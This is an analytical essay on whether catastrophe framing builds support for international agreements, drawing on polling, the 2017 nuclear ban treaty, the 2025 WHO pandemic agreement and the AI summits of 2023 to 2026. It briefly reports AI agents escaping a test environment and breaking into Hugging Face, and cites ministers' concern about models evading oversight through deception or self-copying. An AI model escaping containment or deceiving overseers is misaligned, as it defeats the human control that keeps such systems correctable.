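All these studies took place before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans that month and again in August, recording their reactions as they listened to messages. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that warnings from AI company leaders such as Sam Altman did not persuade conservatives in the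 first round. In the second round, an account of the Hugging Face break-in made catastrophe seem plausible to people who had dismissed it as conjecture. Most had not heard of the incident.

This evidence is weak because Engagious had no control group, does not report how many people took part, and changed other parts of the script between rounds, including adding an acknowledgement that the risk sounds like science fiction. The finding is still worth testing properly, because an example that people can check may persuade those who disbelieve abstract warnings. In the first round, participants also supported six proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe, so people may not need to believe in existential risk to support regulation.

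*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides even weaker evidence, because it surveyed only 89 people, who had chosen to attend a Harvard book event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Afterwards, the median attendee put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 70 percent if development continued unimpeded.

### Fear of AI and fear of rivals

A message that makes people more afraid of AI might not make them want an agreement with China. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early American experiment that compared the race frame with appeals to a shared danger. All participants read that an AI arms race was beginning, and a control group read nothing more. One group also read that the United States must stay ahead of China. Two others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, one with a quotation from Elon Musk and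 the other with Stephen Hawking's appeal to use AI for the good of all people.

Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced support for spending more on military AI but did not clearly increase support for cooperation. The article about common humanity changed neither. Of those who favoured cooperating with China, 29 percent also wanted more military investment, so people who accept that humanity is in danger can still want their own country to arm. The survey predates ChatGPT, when most Americans had probably thought little about the subject, so opinions should have been easier to change than they are now.

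In *Beyond Killer Robots*, a newer survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) found that people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military uses. They had predicted the opposite. One explanation they offer is strategic necessity, meaning that people may see a dangerous technology as one their country must have. This would fit Sears's view that fear of rivals overrides fear of a shared danger. However, Jungherr and colleagues did not vary what people read, so some other difference between the more and less worried could explain the pattern. In every country, support was lowest for weapons that kill without human control, so publics may accept military AI in general and still favour limits on it.

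*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, an experiment published on an online forum, hints that the same scenario can encourage both support for military action and expectations of cooperation. Participants imagined that their advisers had identified an existential threat to national security and recommended a military strike. Of those who read this scenario, 38 percent authorized the strike. This group also put the odds that the United States and China would one day agree to pause AI development at 19 percent, compared with 13 percent in the control group. That difference is only slightly larger than chance would often produce, and the estimates don't show whether participants wanted an agreement.

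Pollsters have asked more directly about the trade-off between regulating AI and staying ahead of China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most of 2,702 registered American voters preferred stricter regulation even if their country might lose its lead. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll for an advocacy group, support for government oversight ranged from 78 percent to 59 percent depending on how it was described, and was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models. These polls suggest that most Americans have not accepted the race frame, but respondents gave up nothing by answering and faced no opposing campaign.

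### Which international rules people want

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large.

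That average differs from the results in the two countries that matter most for an AI agreement. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. People who saw AI as more dangerous cared more about safety. The preference for international rules was stronger among people who favour solving global problems together even if their country gives up some sovereignty. An alarming message could therefore increase demand for safety rules at home but add little support for a treaty, though an experiment would have to test this.

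Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, in *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, seem to have found more enthusiasm. They surveyed 45,135 people in six countries, including China and the United States, in the summer of 2024. Respondents preferred agreements that more countries joined, that the UN led and that had some means of enforcement. But every option in the experiment was an international agreement, so the results don't show whether people would prefer one to national rules. The preference for broad membership and enforcement makes sense if people worry about others free-riding. Respondents most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main concern, ahead of existential risk.

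People who support international rules in principle may still hesitate over a particular partner because they distrust it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans considered their country's dominance in AI very important but still preferred multinational bodies and public-private partnerships to oversee the technology. In parallel surveys, *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) found that Americans and Chinese each trusted their own government most and the other's least. An agreement verified by an international body may therefore be easier to defend at home than one that relies on the rival's word.

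### An official asking for a treaty

None of these climate and AI experiments shows respondents a leader who says that survival is at stake and asks the country to join a specific treaty. Most of the messages come from researchers, journalists or campaigners. The international agreements are imaginary, and respondents do not learn what inspectors could see or which industries would lose money. Research on the nuclear ban treaty comes closer, because it tested arguments about joining a real agreement.

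A useful experiment on AI would describe one treaty and its costs, then randomly assign participants to hear an official warn of catastrophe, an official give a calmer account of the treaty's benefits, or no speech. Some participants would also hear an opponent say that the rival country will cheat. Researchers would need to run the experiment in both the United States and China and survey participants again weeks later, since a shift in opinion that fades in a few days would not help a government through a long ratification debate. They could also tell only some participants that the rival has already accepted inspections. If the warning increased support only among those participants, alarm would be helping people accept a deal that the rival's acceptance of inspections had made credible, as the logic of the collective action problem suggests.

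Surveying the officials who negotiate would be harder, because they are few, they know that researchers may publish their answers, and they have access to intelligence that no survey can reproduce. Experiments with retired diplomats or legislative staff could test whether a foreign leader's public warning makes that leader's promises more believable. The studies of politicians' emails do not address this, because an email from a constituent contains no information about another government's intentions.

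## The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 and the pandemic agreement of 2025

In July 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and in May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted an agreement on preventing and responding to pandemics. Supporters of each described the danger as one that every country shares, and both texts passed by large majorities. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban, and the United States left the pandemic talks four months before the vote. Researchers have tested how official arguments against the nuclear treaty affect public support for joining it.

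### Changing the subject from deterrence

Nuclear-armed governments usually defend their weapons as a deterrent, arguing that nobody will attack a country that can retaliate with overwhelming force. In debates framed this way, the main question is whether nuclear weapons prevent war, and most of the recognized experts are officials and strategists from the countries that have them. Starting in 2010, diplomats, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross pushed governments to discuss what the weapons do to people.

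In April 2010 the Red Cross's president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva about Marcel Junod, a Red Cross doctor who had reached Hiroshima in September 1945. Kellenberger argued that debates about nuclear weapons could not rest only on military doctrine and power politics. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognizes five nuclear powers, obliges them to pursue disarmament and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. In May 2010 its members expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of these weapons. The five powers accepted this wording, so campaigners could later cite it against them.

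Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013. Delegates from 127 governments heard what would happen after a nuclear explosion, and the hosts concluded that no state or international body could give the victims adequate help. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed away, saying that the meeting would distract from practical steps towards disarmament. In February 2014, 146 governments met in Nayarit, Mexico, where the chair called for negotiations on a binding treaty and declared the conference "a point of no return", meaning that the campaign could no longer be reversed.

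The United States and Britain came to the third conference, in Vienna in December 2014, along with more than 150 other governments. Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones, and Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap". More than 120 states eventually endorsed the pledge. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of activist groups, had already been pressing for a ban. It used the same method that had won treaties against landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, in which campaigners described a weapon by what it did to its victims and went ahead without the leading military powers.

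Governments could accept the humanitarian argument even if they disagreed about deterrence. A diplomat could believe that nuclear weapons had prevented a war in Europe and still accept that hospitals would be helpless if deterrence failed. The humanitarian framing also gave doctors, survivors and small states authority they had lacked in discussions of strategy.

The demand for a ban also came from a grievance older than the humanitarian frame. Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, trace the treaty to more than fifty years of dispute over disarmament within the NPT. Many non-nuclear states thought that they had kept their NPT commitments and that the nuclear powers had not. The humanitarian frame put this grievance in a form that more governments could support, but some would probably have pressed for disarmament without it.

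### The vote of July 2017

The UN General Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations. The United States had already sent its NATO allies a paper asking them to vote against the talks and to stay out if they went ahead. On 7 July 2017 the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with Singapore abstaining. The Netherlands, whose parliament had pressed the government to attend, voted against.

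All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, and so did every other NATO member, including Norway, which had started the series of conferences. Japan relies on the American "nuclear umbrella", a promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. It attended the opening session, denounced the effort and left. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020) write in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* that the United States had pressed the Japanese government not to take part, and that none of the 122 states that voted for the treaty had nuclear weapons or was protected by an ally's. Kazakhstan, which voted in favour and has a defence pact with Russia, is a debatable exception.

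On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join the treaty. The humanitarian campaign had described what would happen if deterrence failed. The three governments replied that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for more than 70 years and that the ban was incompatible with it.

They also criticized the treaty's terms. It forbids members to make, possess, host or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join if it commits to a timetable for destroying its arsenal, but the treaty leaves members to decide later who would verify this. Inspection had been central to the Baruch Plan, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the 2017 negotiations, so the negotiators could not arrange to inspect any existing arsenal.

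The nuclear ban treaty took effect in January 2021. By December 2026, 101 countries had signed or joined it, according to *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* by ICAN's executive director (Parke, 2026). At least 74 of them are full parties, and the rest have signed but not ratified.

The first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. In a video message quoted in allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke of the lives and environments that nuclear weapons had destroyed. Kati Juva, a Finnish neurologist representing International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, addressed the delegates as a doctor and appealed to a medical principle for conditions without a cure (IPPNW, 2026). The humanitarian frame is still in use, but the members now also attack the opposing one directly. Parke reports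 that they pledged to "challenge the dangerous fallacy of nuclear deterrence", and the title of their declaration refers to an "acute nuclear threat".

The conference ended in agreement, unlike many larger ones. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that governments adopted the declaration and nine decisions by consensus on 4 December. They set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but made it voluntary and postponed creating a trust fund to pay for it. Even governments that fully accept the humanitarian framing found it easier to agree on the harm nuclear weapons cause than on funding help for victims.

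### How official arguments changed public support

Since 2017 the US government has tried to discredit the treaty, although most Americans favour disarmament. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) tested the effect of such efforts by randomly dividing 1,219 Americans into five groups. Three groups read criticisms attributed to the government, a fourth read that people like them opposed joining, and a control group read no argument against the treaty.

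In the control group, 72 percent of women and 58 percent of men wanted the United States to join, or about 65 percent overall if the group was half women and half men. The table shows the change in support after each message, in percentage points, from *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, a replication by Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023).

| Message against joining | Everyone | Women | Men |
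|---|---|---|---|
| The country needs nuclear weapons as protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| The treaty is a weak institution, with poor enforcement and verification | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| The treaty undermines the norms of the NPT | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| People like you oppose it | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |

The first two arguments cut support to slightly under half. Republicans responded most to the argument about security, and Democrats to the one about weak institutions. Daarstad and colleagues found no serious errors in the original analysis, and the results hardly changed when they measured party loyalty differently.

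These estimates are fairly rough. With about 240 people in each group, the margin of error for the whole sample is about nine points, so the experiment cannot show whether the security argument or the institutional one works better. Chance alone would produce an effect as large as that of the NPT argument about one time in eighteen. The comparison between women and men is even less reliable because the groups are half that size. Men's apparent increase in support after reading about the NPT is small enough to be due to chance.

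Herzog and colleagues also found that the messages had little effect on what people thought of nuclear weapons themselves. Americans could turn against the treaty while still disliking the weapons. An official who wants to keep the country out of the treaty can therefore move many people by saying that it would not work, without disputing what a nuclear explosion would do to a city.

The experiment did not test the humanitarian frame, because no group read a vivid account of the victims or a reply to the official criticisms. In a real ratification debate, ICAN and the Red Cross would answer those criticisms, and the Belgian experiment on competing climate arguments suggests that opposing messages partly offset each other. The drop of 17 to 19 points is best read as the effect a government campaign might have soon after people hear it, if nobody answers it.

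A parallel experiment in Japan had a very different result. Baron and colleagues surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019 and found that 75 percent wanted Japan to join the treaty, with 18 percent opposed. Support stayed between 72 and 75 percent in every group, even when people read the Japanese government's arguments, including a warning that the treaty might weaken the American nuclear umbrella, or an invented claim that 74 percent of people like them were against joining.

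Japan's history is the obvious explanation. Decades of survivors' testimony may have given people there a settled view that a paragraph of criticism cannot change, while most Americans were probably hearing about the subject for the first time. The survey began on the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when the Japanese news pays most attention to the survivors, but other polls at different times have also found majorities for joining.

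Japan did not join the treaty despite this solid support. APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW* compares a 2021 poll, in which 71 percent of the public favoured joining, with a survey of members of parliament, in which only 28 percent did. The issue may not matter enough to voters to change how they vote, and many may want both the treaty and American protection. *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, by Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, cites research in which the same Western publics support nuclear strikes in some circumstances and also want to abolish nuclear weapons. Japan is the clearest case of a government putting its alliance first even though the framing had persuaded the public.

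### The pandemic appeal of March 2021

On 30 March 2021, a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, some two dozen heads of state and government published a joint article calling for a pandemic treaty. The signatories included Boris Johnson, Angela Merkel, Emmanuel Macron, Cyril Ramaphosa and WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus. They called the pandemic the biggest challenge to the global community since the 1940s and compared the moment with the founding of the United Nations after the Second World War. They wrote that another pandemic was a matter of "not if, but when" and that COVID-19 had shown that "nobody is safe until everyone is safe".

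The article had the full story of a threat, a decisive moment and a way out, but the leaders of the United States, China and Russia did not sign it. In December 2021, WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement by May 2024. They missed that deadline and settled on a text in April 2025. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, then insisted on a vote, saying that the agreement violated national sovereignty. On 19 May, a committee of the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members sit, approved the agreement by 124 votes to none. Eleven countries abstained, including Russia, Italy, Poland, Iran and Israel. The full Assembly adopted it the next day.

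The United States did not vote on the pandemic agreement. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump had ordered the country to leave WHO and stop negotiating. His order removed a country with one of the world's largest pharmaceutical industries from an agreement that is largely about who gets vaccines.

### Sovereignty and fair access

Opponents in the United States and Europe said the pandemic agreement would let an unelected body impose lockdowns or vaccine mandates. In May 2024 all 49 Republican senators urged President Joe Biden not to support it. Negotiators responded by stating in the text that nothing in it gives WHO the power to order changes in national law, travel bans, vaccinations or lockdowns. This addressed the objection but did not win over the agreement's main critics. In July 2025 the Trump administration also cited sovereignty when it rejected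 a separate set of changes to WHO's health regulations, and it has since made a similar case against global governance of AI.

Developing countries had a different complaint, that rich governments had protected their own people first during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rich countries had bought most of the early vaccines, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten Africans were fully vaccinated. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant that November, other countries closed their borders to its travellers. Poorer countries therefore had reason to doubt the claim that nobody is safe until everyone is.

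A country where an outbreak starts has something to bargain with, because it is usually the first to have samples of the new virus or its genetic sequence, which companies need to develop tests and vaccines. Indonesia used this leverage in 2007, when it withheld bird flu samples because it did not expect to be able to afford the resulting vaccines. Under the 2025 agreement, countries would share pathogens quickly, and participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20 percent of their production of relevant vaccines, drugs and tests during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

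The negotiators weakened several other provisions to reach a deal. An early draft supported temporary patent waivers during a pandemic, but the final text does not require them. It encourages companies to transfer technology to poorer countries, but only on terms they accept willingly. No institution can punish a government that breaks the rules. The most important issue the negotiators postponed was how to exchange pathogens for medicines, and they left the details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit sharing". Governments could therefore adopt the agreement in 2025 without settling the hardest question about costs.

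### An agreement that nobody can sign

Countries cannot sign or ratify the pandemic agreement until they finish its annex, as WHO (2026) explains. The agreement will take effect only after 60 ratifications, and in December 2026 it had none. Negotiators were supposed to present the annex to the Assembly in May 2026, but all member states backed an extension, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The new deadline is May 2027.

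The main dispute is over who controls the pathogens and when companies take on obligations. Under the African countries' "federated" model, samples and data would stay with countries or regions. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that a manufacturer would have to accept the conditions of those countries or regions and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before getting access. The European Union has proposed a "hybrid" model. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, notes that both models include binding contracts and a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, but differ over where data would be held and when a company would start to owe something in return.

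The timing of that obligation matters because a genetic sequence is easy to copy. If a company can download it from an open database, the country that found the virus loses its bargaining power. More than 80 states submitted draft standard contracts in December 2025, and they want WHO to have legally enforceable claims before an emergency begins. At the talks in November 2026, Algeria, speaking for African countries, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". Indonesia said that no country wanted to depend on charity, much the same objection it had made nineteen years earlier.

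American critics have thus used sovereignty to argue against an international body, while developing countries use it to keep control of samples that they could trade for vaccines. *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information* (Patnaik, 2026) identifies this control as the central design problem. The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained of ideological polarization (Cullinan, 2026, *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'*). But the dispute is also an ordinary one about who pays, and a shared belief in the danger does not resolve it.

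WHO has kept using the language of 2021. Tedros said in May 2026 that the next pandemic was "a matter of when, not if", and in November that a pathogen anywhere could become a threat everywhere. In June WHO told governments in its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) that the world "must finish what it started". But after the September round, some delegates said there was no reason to rush, "given the stakes involved", according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). If a bad system could leave a country without vaccines for decades, high stakes are a reason to hold out for better terms. On 13 November the members again promised to finish the annex by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

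### Changing norms without the great powers

Supporters of the nuclear ban did not expect the nuclear powers to sign it in 2017. They hoped to make possessing nuclear weapons shameful, so that voters, investors and allied governments would gradually pressure the states that had not joined. *The potential stigmatizing effect of the Treaty* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) examined this possibility soon after the vote. The United States never joined the landmine ban either, but for many years it largely stopped using landmines.

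Some evidence supports this reading. In January 2018 the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. In November 2022 the G20, which includes Russia, China and the United States, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The American paper of 2016 also shows that officials expected a ban to make military cooperation with allies harder, since a government is unlikely to lobby so firmly against a text it thinks is meaningless. But fear of nuclear war in Ukraine, rather than the treaty, could explain the G20's declaration.

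Nuclear-armed states have mostly moved away from the treaty's aims. *Challenging hierarchies in the nuclear order* defends the treaty's deeper influence on norms but concedes that no warhead is known to have been dismantled because of it. World Politics Review's *The Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Is Already Working* acknowledges similar difficulties, including Russia's repeated hints that it might use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Gibbons (2017) noted in *The Nuclear Ban Treaty* that, at about the time of the 2017 vote, Germany revealed it had examined whether it could legally help pay for French and British nuclear weapons. Belarus has since agreed to host Russian nuclear weapons.

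The landmine precedent has weakened too. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia. A norm against a weapon can influence countries outside the treaty for decades, but these five had fully accepted the norm and still gave it up when they thought they needed landmines again. Nine years may be too short to judge the nuclear ban, but its defenders would make a stronger case if they specified which changes in spending or doctrine they expect, and by when.

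The alternative reading, that the humanitarian frame persuaded mainly states with little to give up, fits the treaty's membership better. Nearly all the states that voted for the ban had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT. States with more to lose often supported the humanitarian effort but did not join the treaty. Norway hosted the Oslo conference, then followed NATO in staying away from the negotiations. Sweden voted for the treaty but declined to sign it in 2019, and joined NATO in 2024. Switzerland also voted in favour and has not joined. These governments had heard the humanitarian case as fully as any other, so a lack of information cannot explain their choice.

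This reading needs changing for the pandemic agreement. France, Germany, Japan and China voted for it, and all have drug companies that would have to share their products. Voting for it in 2025 committed them to little, because the annex that will define those duties did not yet exist. The frame attracted countries with something to lose while the loss was still in the future, and progress slowed once negotiators turned to the sharing duties. The norm-change reading is hard to test here because the agreement does not yet bind any country.

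### What an actual catastrophe added

The leaders of 2021 did not have to persuade anyone that a pandemic could happen. WHO estimates that COVID-19 caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, and every government had just watched its hospitals and economy suffer. This probably explains why WHO's members agreed to negotiate within nine months of the appeal. The campaign against nuclear weapons also pointed to real victims, but it began 65 years after the bombings, and most governments had never experienced anything similar.

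The pandemic also left grievances that a hypothetical danger would not have. African governments resented waiting for vaccines, and many American conservatives resented lockdowns. Both groups believed that the disease was contagious and that another would come, though they disagreed about how dangerous COVID-19 had been. These experiences made each group suspicious of a different part of the proposed agreement. Governments also took four years to agree on a text, finishing long after WHO had declared the emergency over.

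New outbreaks have had little effect on the talks. Patnaik observed that in September 2026 diplomats were debating the annex while health authorities fought an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The diplomats still did not reach agreement.

A much smaller disaster had led to binding rules more quickly. The respiratory disease SARS killed about 800 people in 2003, and in 2005 WHO's members adopted revised International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report dangerous outbreaks. SARS sped up a revision that had been under way since 1995. Reporting outbreaks also costs far less than sharing vaccines, and the regulations bind every WHO member that does not formally reject them. Amendments agreed in 2024 therefore took effect for most countries in September 2025 without a separate ratification campaign, though not for the United States.

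## AI summits from Bletchley to Delhi, 2023 to early 2026

When political leaders began to describe AI as a danger to humanity in 2023, they borrowed the words of scientists and company executives. On 30 May that year the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, reported more than 350 signatories. They included the heads of three leading AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic) and scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

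The Center for AI Safety kept its statement on extinction risk short to make it easier for experts to voice their concern and to learn how many others shared it. Like the Toronto conference of 1988, the statement compared a new danger to nuclear war. But it named no point of no return and proposed no remedy, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, its director, Dan Hendrycks, called for the same effort that the world had put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. That precedent is mixed, because the nuclear powers agreed on limits only after building large arsenals. In a July 2023 poll cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the statement.

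Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the sentence to the European Parliament that September in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (von der Leyen, 2023). She added that AI was moving faster than its developers had expected, which left "a narrowing window of opportunity" to guide it. She called for minimum global standards and a scientific panel like the IPCC. She also urged the Parliament to finish the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, so the warning helped her promote a law she already wanted.

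The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the sentence six weeks later but immediately softened it. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said this was not a risk to be "losing sleep over right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He promised not to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Sunak had raised a threat to human survival without asking for exceptional measures. In 1983, American experts writing about the climate had also treated uncertainty as a reason to study a danger before acting on it.

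### What governments agreed at Bletchley

Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. He invited China despite objections, because he thought a serious strategy had to try to engage every leading AI power. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a joint declaration.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, states that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It mentions deliberate misuse and the difficulty of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, and expresses particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". "Catastrophic" could describe a large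 cyberattack as well as the end of humanity, so governments could sign without deciding whether they believed the Center's sentence.

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 committed to very little. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support a research network and meet again in 2024. On everything else they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", and they recognized that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. They encouraged companies to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities, but did not require it. The declaration did not restrict any AI system or appoint inspectors.

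The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) calls the Bletchley Declaration "a landmark agreement". The praise is partly deserved, because the United States and China, despite their rivalry, signed the same description of the danger less than a year after ChatGPT drew wide attention to the subject. But a smaller group discussed practical cooperation on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants in a statement on testing new models, and China is not among them.

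The summit's most lasting results were institutions. Sunak had proposed an expert panel inspired by the IPCC, and by May 2024 an international group of scientists had published an interim report on the safety of advanced AI. As with climate change in 1988, governments found it easier to organize research on a danger than to restrict the activity causing it.

### Thresholds in Seoul

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals". The first summit had been named for safety, which was now one of three themes. But a longer statement by ministers, reproduced with the leaders' text in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes the dangers more specifically than any other summit text.

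The ministers wrote of "severe" rather than "catastrophic" risks. For example, they said a model might substantially help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

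Agreed thresholds would have given governments a shared limit to monitor, like the one in the laboratory games, but crossing it would have carried no automatic penalty. The Independent reported that China took part in the Seoul talks but did not sign the ministers' statement. The text that came closest to setting a practical trigger for action therefore lacked the signature of one of the two leading AI powers.

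### Paris and the change of subject

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. The summit's statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) concentrates on access to AI, jobs, energy use and the gap between rich and poor countries. It commends the earlier summits for their work on safety and notes the voluntary commitments made there. The only specific risks it promises to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", such as the spread of false content. It does not mention the thresholds promised in Seoul, biological weapons or the loss of human control.

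Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, including China and India, as did the EU and the African Union. ThePrint reported that the United States and Britain refused. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. Britain therefore objected partly because it did too little about the harder security risks.

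In his *Remarks* (2025), the American vice president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. His best-known line, quoted in the Journal, was "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He also said the United States would keep its lead and ensure that the most powerful systems were built there with American chips.

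European leaders were changing their language too. In 2023, von der Leyen argued that AI's unexpected speed made it urgent to guide the technology responsibly. By 2025, she was using the prospect of rapid progress to argue for haste. Von der Leyen (2025), in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, noted that some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, then called on Europe to "act and accelerate". She said that "the AI race is far from over" and announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion of investment. She still defended the AI Act as a single set of safety rules, but she promised to cut red tape.

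### Delhi, where both powers signed again

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country. The summit's stated aim was "demonstrable impact", with an emphasis on inclusive growth, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The declaration, as given in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

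Governments described AI's risks less urgently in Delhi than they had at Bletchley. At Bletchley, they affirmed that it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of AI's "potential risks", while in Delhi they noted that it remained "important" to deepen their understanding of its "potential security aspects". They kept a mild version of the decisive-moment frame, writing that "the choices that we make today" would shape the world of future generations, but those choices now concerned how to spread AI's benefits rather than how to avoid a catastrophe.

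| Summit | Who supported the main text | US | China | Wording on danger | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Joint research, another meeting, action "as appropriate" |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | "severe risks" from weapons and loss of oversight | Work on risk thresholds and testing |
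| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | "risks of AI to information integrity" | Work on access, energy and jobs |
| Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organizations at first | Yes | Yes | "potential security aspects" | Voluntary sharing of tools and knowledge |

The number of countries and organizations endorsing the Delhi text later rose to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* considers the American endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris. But American opposition to international rules had not softened. The day before the declaration came out, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). The United States could still endorse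 the text because it imposed no rules, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

The United States and China both signed the main text at two summits, once with a grave warning in it and once without. The warning did not deter either country in 2023, when signing required nothing of them. These summits do not show whether it would have persuaded them to accept a real limit, because no host asked them to.

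### Racing and restraint

Vance's promise to "safeguard America's advantage" is an example of the race frame. The policy predates his speech, as President Joe Biden's administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a year before both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, presented the change since then as one of emphasis, crediting Vance with refocusing the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

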